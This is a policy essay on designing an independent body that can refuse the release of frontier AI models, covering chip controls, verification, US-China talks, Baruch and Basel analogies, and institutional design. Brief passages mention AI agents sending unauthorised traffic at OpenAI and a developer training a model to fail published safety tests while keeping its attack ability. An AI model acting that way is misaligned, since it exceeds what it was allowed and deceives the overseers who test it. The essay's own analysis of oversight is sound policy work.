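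If chip controls lengthen the US lead over China, a regulator has more time to refuse a model before China catches up. But the controls also encourage China to smuggle chips, design better ones and use those it has more efficiently. They also depend on the president, and Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years. Trying to keep chips from China also makes it harder for a government to reach other agreements with it.

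### Chips in exchange for certified regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips to reward countries that regulate their AI laboratories. The proposal is modelled on nuclear regulation, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safeguards and inspects facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars countries from exporting nuclear material to states without those safeguards. An International AI Agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

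Suppose a country, D, wants to import chips for large data centres. It would first have to regulate its own developers. They would have to notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computing (the common threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations) and later submit a risk assessment. They would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report how they used their largest data centres. Eventually a regulator would decide whether each risky model could be released. Once the international agency had checked that D applied these rules, D could import the chips.

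If D's president later overruled the regulator to help a local company, D could lose its certification and its supply of new chips. Stockpiling would not protect D for long, because new generations quickly make old chips uncompetitive. The agreement would therefore work like the penalty in Lohmann's model of central banking, which deters overrides without ruling them out. It would also discourage what Belfield calls "compute havens", countries that attract laboratories by leaving them unregulated.

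The chip supply chain makes the agreement more practical than it sounds. Belfield reports that the best AI chips are about one in 400,000 chips, so the agreement could exempt nearly all others. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

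The plan works least well against the United States and China, the two countries at the centre of the objection. Nobody could easily punish the United States for overruling its own regulator. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes machines that Taiwan needs, so they could in theory cut off American buyers, but both rely on American military protection. China already can't buy the best chips, so threatening to withhold them would add no pressure. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He points out that his agreement would at least let China regain access by accepting verified safeguards, which the present controls do not.

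Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might also resent a system in which a few countries decide who may own powerful computers. Many states have made the same complaint about the NPT. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to develop. The IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model rules for inspections.

### What could inspectors check?

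Belfield would start with a registry that identified every advanced chip and recorded each sale. Reports from only six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could then check a random sample. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent. If inspectors ask to see 200 chips at random, they have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^200). A country that moved only 200 chips would probably escape notice, but it couldn't train a frontier model with them.

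A chip's response time could also help prove where it is. An inspector's computer sends the chip a mathematical challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A bad connection can also slow a reply, so the test is better at confirming that a chip is nearby than at showing that it is far away.

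Several proposals go further and would let someone outside the data centre stop a chip from working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips might need regular cryptographic approval to keep working. Belfield describes a version in which several parties would each have to approve a large training run before it could start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) looks at chips that could prove their users were following agreed rules, including users in countries outside the agreement. These chips would be hard to sell to a rival, who would reasonably worry that the other side could switch off its data centres in a crisis.

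Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. One idea is to make chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that users could probably adapt existing specialised chips for training, so designers would have to make new ones deliberately bad at it. It also finds that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later breaks the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, tries to limit that danger by allowing a cap on the number of AI chips made each year, so that a country that left would not have a large surplus of them.

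States could check an agreement on releases much more easily than one on training. If China sells a model or publishes its weights, everyone can see it without inspecting a data centre. An American regulator would know within hours that China had broken a promise to test models before release. But China could keep that promise while secretly training a far more capable model, which is what a government worried about losing its military lead would fear most.

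### An atomic authority and a banking rule

Governments have tried before to restrain dangerous competition by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines. The authority would be able to inspect any country for secret projects. The permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto action against themselves, but Baruch insisted that they give up the veto over punishing violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working.

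The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with existing weapons destroyed before controls began. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to admit inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. It also expected to be outvoted in a body where most members were American allies. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it then stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin already had a weapons programme under way and might have rejected any plan, but giving up the veto made this one especially unattractive. Removing the veto stopped violators from using it to protect themselves, but it also gave states that expected to be outvoted a reason not to join.

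Bank regulators had more success in 1988. After many loans to Latin America went bad, American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. American banks objected that foreign rivals, above all in Japan, could hold less and so lend more cheaply. This objection might have stopped the reform, but it became an argument for holding all countries' banks to the same standard. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard that they might apply to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan soon joined the talks. The Basel Committee, a group of supervisors and central bankers from twelve countries, then agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

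In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that American politicians pursued the Basel accord largely to shift the cost of tougher rules onto foreign banks. If so, the agreement depended less on shared concern for safety than on how much Japanese banks valued access to New York and London. Tom Wheeler, quoted in TechCentral, says the Basel Committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. National regulators, though not the committee itself, could impose them, and markets would distrust a bank that fell short.

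The two cases differ in what each side had to risk. A Japanese bank that raised its capital ratio over four years lost some profit, but it could lower the ratio again if others cheated. A Soviet government that admitted inspectors could not have taken back what the inspectors learned, and it might not have survived if the Americans then kept their bombs. Compliance was also easier to check in banking, because supervisors could use accounts that banks already had to produce, while checking Soviet atomic work would have required inspections on site.

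A rule on selling models to the public would be fairly similar to the Basel accords on bank capital. Companies in both countries want foreign customers, releases are visible, and either country could resume them if the other cheated. American laboratories might lobby for such a rule if it also bound their competitors in the other country. A limit on training would be much closer to the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, because each state would have to give up a possible military advantage while relying on inspections it did not fully trust.

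Even the Basel rules remain vulnerable to competition. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the latest rules by a year, to wait until it was clearer what the United States would do.

### China's own approval system

Chinese laboratories have needed official clearance for most public services for years, although the objection usually assumes they can release whatever they like. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions they should not answer. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes the system as a release gate.

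China's rules leave large gaps. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, and the required tests deal mainly with political and other forbidden content, so they might not reveal that a model could attack a power grid. The regulator also answers to the Communist Party's leadership, so it lacks the kind of independence that Baruch or the Federal Reserve's founders had in mind. China's experience shows that a state in a technological race will hold back its own companies for years when its leaders want that control, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a regulator blocked releases against those leaders' wishes.

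In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and required companies to register exports immediately, before the list was final. The Straits Times reports that the draft covers the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or rank among the world's top ten. The stated aims are to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control.

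Such controls could in principle stop C from publishing dangerous weights, which no American regulator can do. They seem unlikely to do so soon, because the draft promises simple procedures, including automatic licences, for open-source models. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to a state-linked account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

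### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name.

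On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part most useful to a release authority, because if American and Chinese testers used similar methods, each government could better judge whether the other's approvals were reliable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep to a safe pace if each quickly learns what the other is doing. An exchange of testing methods, however, would reveal much less than access to the AI models themselves.

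The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced no major breakthrough. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its official account. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither government has publicly promised to delay a model or to respect the other's refusals. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

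Trump has ruled out going much further. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Yet his administration kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days in June. It evidently accepts that a delay can be justified despite the race with China, at least when it chooses the delay itself.

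### How far could democracies slow down alone?

Amodei's position lies between Trump's and support for a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

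He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The present lead would probably not provide that much time. If the democracies are seven months ahead and slow to half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 14 months. By then the democracies have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven months. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer, but the gain would still be seven months.

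The democracies gain more time if China, with less to copy, slows down too. If they go at half speed and China at 80 per cent, their lead lasts about 23 months, and the slowdown gains them nearly 12. That just about reaches the lower end of Amodei's range, provided every democratic laboratory takes part and chip controls hold. To gain the second year, the democracies would need a longer lead than they have now, or China would have to agree to slow down.

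## Which design features would let such a body keep saying no?

Political scientists distinguish a regulator's formal independence, which the law gives it, from its actual independence, which shows in how it behaves, and the two often differ. Cukierman and colleagues found that the length of a central bank governor's legal term, together with the decade, explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in how often governors changed. Turnover is also an imperfect guide to actual independence. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found, in a very large sample of countries, that turnover often had no significant link with inflation once other influences were taken into account, and that any remaining link depended on including countries with high inflation.

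Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators of other kinds in 17 Western European countries. They scored an agency as less independent if its chiefs changed often or tended to leave within six months of a change of government. Legal protection predicted this kind of independence only modestly, with a one-standard-deviation increase in protection raising independence by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. The effect of legal protection fell just short of statistical significance when they counted departures within nine or 12 months instead of six.

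Legal and actual independence were almost unrelated in these data before adjusting for differences between countries (correlation 0.03). One possible reason is that governments write the strongest protections where independence is most at risk. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) argues that governments delegate partly because they fear a successor will undo their policies. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti 2010) compares 16 regulators and concludes that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's seemed less independent in practice.

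These findings are a reason to expect little from a statute that declares a body independent, but they don't test most of what an AI body would need. Hanretty and Koop measure independence by counting who leaves office, so a regulator who stays by obeying the government can look independent, as can a central bank governor. Their legal index also gives very little weight to funding and doesn't cover whether the regulated companies have rivals.

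### Coverage, terms and money

**Coverage of close rivals** addresses Laboratory A's fear that B will take its customers. The body needs authority over every developer that could soon match A, including foreign ones that sell in the same market. A rival can escape coverage by training its model with less compute than the threshold. If training methods become twice as efficient each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, half of FRONTIER's threshold. The body should therefore be able to add a developer by name when its models perform as well on tests as those already covered.

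**Long, staggered terms** protect members from the government. If one seat falls vacant each year, a president fills four seats in a four-year term. That is a majority on a board of seven with seven-year terms, but one short of a majority on a board of nine with nine-year terms.

Members' terms should not be renewable. Hanretty and Koop found few clear dismissals among their cases. Far more often, governments that wanted a different policy declined to reappoint someone. Portugal's government did this to Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he quarrelled with ministers over his treatment of former state-owned utilities.

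A rule allowing dismissal only for cause would also help, but *Trump v. Slaughter* probably rules it out for an American AI regulator. Presidents can also apply pressure without dismissing anyone. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* describes an executive order directing the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's. Secure terms may also matter less than their prominence in these debates suggests. In the studies of industrial countries that the Congressional Research Service reviewed, isolating a central bank's board from politics had a negligible effect on inflation.

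**Protected funding** would help the body resist pressure from both the laboratories and the legislature. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, lists three requirements for independence: control over the policy instruments, job security, and a budget set for more than one year at a time. Tucker does not count the US Securities and Exchange Commission as independent, because Congress votes on its budget every year.

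An AI body would cost little by the industry's standards. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good engineer, 100 staff would cost $100 million. A charge of 0.15 per cent on the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes over twelve months, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, would cover that. But a charge that rises with spending on computing would give the body a financial interest in the industry's growth, and A could put the body's budget at risk by threatening to leave. Congress could avoid both problems by fixing the total to be raised for several years and letting the rate adjust to meet it.

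### Access and triggers

**Direct access to models and staff** prevents a laboratory from deciding what the body knows. The body's examiners would run their own tests on the model with its safeguards switched off, read internal logs, and question employees without a manager present. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want every limit on access recorded and published, so that exceptions cannot grow unnoticed.

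Giving the body access to a developer's records does not guarantee that it will understand them. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Outsiders with the same logs might have taken just as long, though they would have had less reason to hope the traffic was harmless.

**Triggers written in advance** help the body resist the argument that a particular model is a special case. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. An AI body might announce that it will refuse any model that breaks into a test copy of a power grid's control system, until the developer's safeguards stop the attack.

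A trigger hardly restrains a laboratory that can choose how many attempts the examiners make. Suppose A's model succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts. If the examiners make 20 attempts, there is a 54 per cent chance that all of them fail and the model passes. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but a criminal can make thousands. A developer can also train a model to fail the published tasks while it can still carry out similar attacks, so the body should announce the kind of test and the pass mark but keep the exact tasks secret.

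### Deadlines, orders, overrides and appeals

**The default when a deadline passes** determines who gains from delay. If silence counts as approval, A benefits from sending its documents late, and a government can get a model released by understaffing the body. If silence counts as refusal, A has good reason to help the examiners finish, but a government that dislikes A could keep A's model off the market by doing nothing.

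Rasser is more worried about that second danger. The agency he proposes could start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order, but it would have to produce a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. These limits would have provided real protection in June 2026. But for A's power-grid model, missing one deadline could end the restriction with two months of safeguard work still to do.

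The right default when the body misses a deadline probably depends on whether anyone can undo the release. If the company plans to publish the weights, a missed deadline should count as a refusal. For a service that the company can switch off, it could allow a limited release to selected customers. That would harm the company less than a refusal and still leave the body to decide on a wider release.

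**Graduated powers** give the body options between approving a model and banning it. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards, and conditional deployment for a moderate increase in the risk of misuse. A body that can order small changes is less likely to hold back for fear of doing too much damage, as FINMA probably did with Credit Suisse. But the body can also use conditions to avoid refusing a release that it should refuse. If A's safeguards do not work, a promise to monitor customers is no substitute for three more months of work on them, so the triggers should specify which dangers call for a refusal.

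**A public and costly override** is meant for the times when an elected government insists on a release. Lohmann's model explains why a costly override can be better than none. Under Tucker's principles, the law would state any such power explicitly and require openness about its use. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of whoever overrules a stop, with the reason. An official who might otherwise have overruled the stop in a private telephone call would then have to defend the decision after an accident.

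An override does little good if the president can still sway the body in private. A president might prefer quietly persuading five members to signing an override, so the body should publish a log of its contacts with the White House and the laboratories. Signing could also do a president little political harm. If most voters believe that any delay helps China, a president might be glad to take the credit.

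**Prompt appeal** protects A from an arbitrary or vindictive refusal, and makes it harder for A to claim that political pressure is its only recourse. A court might have 30 days to rule. The refusal has to stay in force until then, or A could release the model just by filing an appeal. Judges are poorly placed to repeat the tests, so they would do better to check whether the body followed its published rules and had evidence for its finding. Tucker suggests this kind of light review for well-designed agencies, and a stricter one that weighs proportionality where basic rights are at stake. A would certainly claim that a refusal restricts speech, so the court might apply the stricter review.

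### Features that work against each other

A trigger is useful because nobody can change it in the middle of a dispute, but the science changes faster than most rulebooks. The body could tighten a trigger immediately but wait six months before loosening one. A developer could not then escape a refusal by getting the standard lowered, and the body could still respond to a newly discovered danger at once. Old restrictions would accumulate, however, and some would eventually block harmless models. The body could prevent this by letting each trigger expire after two years unless renewed, but that would bring a lobbying campaign every two years.

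Close access to a laboratory makes it harder for examiners to keep their distance from the industry. An examiner who spends four years at laboratory A knows where the problems are and has also made friends there. Moving examiners to another laboratory every two years would weaken those ties, but half of each 20-person team would then be new to its laboratory every year.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a cooling-off period before an examiner can work for a laboratory. Few specialists would accept this without compensation. If 20 of the 100 staff left each year and the body paid each of them $1 million a year to stay away for two years, it would be paying 40 former employees at any time, adding $40 million a year to a payroll of $100 million. That would be expensive by a government's standards, but probably better than having examiners who hope for a job at the company they examine.

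Long terms have a similar drawback. A member appointed to a nine-year term in 2017 would have taken office before ChatGPT existed and still been voting in 2026. Staff can supply current knowledge, but members then depend on them as the FAA's managers depended on Boeing's engineers, although the staff at least work for the regulator.

### One design under three shocks

Suppose Congress creates a body with these rules:

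- It covers A, B and every other developer of comparable models that sells in the United States.
- Nine members serve single nine-year terms. Approval takes five votes, counted against all nine seats, filled or not.
- Congress fixes its budget for five years and raises the money from a charge on computing.
- It keeps 20 examiners at each laboratory and publishes its triggers. Relaxing one takes six months.
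- Nobody may release a covered model without approval, and a missed deadline does not count as approval.
- The president can overrule a refusal by publishing a signed finding, which takes effect after 60 days.
- A court must decide an appeal within 30 days, and the refusal stands until it does.

The body finds that A's power-grid model meets a trigger and refuses to approve it for three months.

**A rival releases first.** B finishes its model two months later, but the approval requirement covers B too, so it cannot take A's customers in the meantime. Laboratory C, in China, is a harder case because it does not need the body's approval. If C publishes a model's weights on day 45, American customers can download them, and A tells the body that waiting is now pointless.

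Whether A is right depends on what C's model can do. The examiners should run the same grid test on it. If C's model fails, A's model would still add a new danger, and the refusal should stand. If C's model succeeds as often as A's, the remaining 45 days protect very little, and the body should probably approve A's model. The published trigger matters most here because it makes the body respond to a test result instead of to the news that a rival has released something. A body that kept refusing after this had stopped helping would be stubborn, and would soon lose its defenders.

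Suppose the president demands approval of a model and, in the worst case, courts let the president dismiss members at will. The president has appointed four of the nine members and dismisses the other five. The remaining four cannot approve the model because approval takes five votes, and replacements normally need the Senate's consent. Without approval, the model stays unreleased by default. If the law had required only a majority of the members present, the four loyal members could have approved it immediately.

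The president can still use the override. If the president signs the finding on the day of the refusal, A can release the model after 60 days instead of 90. A president might decide that saving A a month is not worth taking responsibility for the consequences. The 60-day delay would do little harm in a real emergency, because the government itself could use the model immediately.

This leaves a gap, because A could release the model anyway and the president could tell the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Congress could close the gap by letting state attorneys general and competing laboratories sue to stop an unapproved release. B would have a strong reason to sue, since it would lose customers every day that A broke the rule. Competition would then help enforce the refusal, although B might also bring weak cases just to slow A down.

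**The laboratory threatens to move abroad.** A's threat has little force in a three-month dispute. Coverage matters most here, because it depends on where a model is sold, not where A trains it. A fixed budget also helps, since the body loses no funding if A leaves. Offering A an early, limited release to power companies would also give it less to gain by leaving.

The threat is more serious over several years. A could build its next models in a country that lets it publish the weights, or new companies might never set up in the United States. The body cannot prevent this, and perhaps should not try, since elected politicians should decide how many laboratories the country needs. A would presumably take its threat to the president and Congress anyway, and no feature in the list stops Congress from repealing the whole law.

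### Should unelected officials have this power?

Many people would object to such a body even if it worked as designed, because nine unelected people could keep a technology from the whole country and voters who disagreed could not remove them.

Tucker takes this objection seriously, despite having been an unelected official himself. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise alone does not justify insulating a body from politics, because experts could publish advice and let politicians decide. He thinks the better justification is that politicians cannot credibly commit to an aim that the public broadly shares. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions for delegation. A body deciding on AI releases would meet some of them better than others.

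| Tucker's condition | Would an AI release body meet it? |
|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Partly: a trigger can be precise, but nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of risk |
| Society has stable preferences about a major social cost | Partly: few people want a catastrophe, but they disagree about what to give up to avoid one |
| Politicians have trouble committing themselves | Yes |
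| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Only where rivals are covered; many of the experts work for laboratories |
| The body makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Doubtful, since a refusal can affect jobs and military strength |
| The legislature can oversee it | With difficulty, if much of the evidence is secret |
| Public esteem can tie officials to the goal | Possibly, but nobody has tried |

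A body with a narrow mandate, limited to mass casualties, attacks on essential systems and loss of control, is much easier to defend than one that also has to protect jobs or fair competition. Congress would have to set the acceptable level of risk after a public debate and leave the body to apply it. If Congress cannot agree on a level, Tucker's reasoning suggests that the body should advise in public and leave the decision to politicians.

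Secrecy would be a lasting problem. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime, because legislators can judge it only after a bank fails. An AI body could publish its reasons immediately and its evidence after a year or so, once the dangerous details were less useful to attackers.

Tucker argues that an independent agency should not be able to impose ruinous fines. But to deter an early release, the expected penalty has to exceed what the laboratory gains from it, and for a leading model that could be a very large sum. It may be best to leave large penalties to the courts and give the body only the power to keep a model off the market.

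### What would refusals cost, and who would benefit?

Delay harms people who would have used the model. Suppose that A's customers lose $5 billion in benefits over the three months, and that the extra work on safeguards cuts the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The delay is then worth its cost if the disaster would do more than $500 billion of damage. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, the delay would save only $10 million on average.

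This seems to me to be the strongest practical objection.

A body that refused every model able to cause $1 billion in damage, however unlikely the damage, would often do more harm than good. The law should require it to weigh probability as well as severity, and to prefer a limited release wherever that removes most of the danger.

Regulation can also protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because compliance takes a bigger share of a small competitor's sales. If preparing for a review costs $10 million, that is 0.02 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year and 10 per cent for one that sells $100 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services and rules in proportion to a model's capability, but acknowledge that these would narrow the gap without closing it. Paying for the tests out of the general charge on computing would help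 further. A small company with a dangerous model would rightly still have to wait.

The body would also have great power over the industry. It would know how far each laboratory had got, and by holding laboratory A back for two months it could let laboratory B catch up. Under Tucker's precepts, which offer some protection, members vote as equals after deliberation, no single politician appoints them all, and the people who write the rules are separate from those who judge individual cases. Examiners could test models on the laboratories' own premises, so that the body never held model weights that someone could steal. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act, which would make it easier to notice if the body was strict with A and lenient with B.

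A last objection is that the body could not judge the models well enough or fast enough. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every 60 days and its examiners need 90 days to check each one. In a year the laboratory finishes six models and the examiners check four. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions carried from one model to the next "review debt", and want laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and to check.

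If nobody may release an unchecked model, releases can go only as fast as the examiners work. Critics could fairly call this a bottleneck if the examiners were slow because Congress had underpaid them. But if a well-staffed team with full access still needs 90 days, the laboratory's managers probably don't understand the model much better than the examiners do after 60. More examiners would help up to a point. Beyond that, releasing sooner would mean releasing a model that nobody has properly examined.
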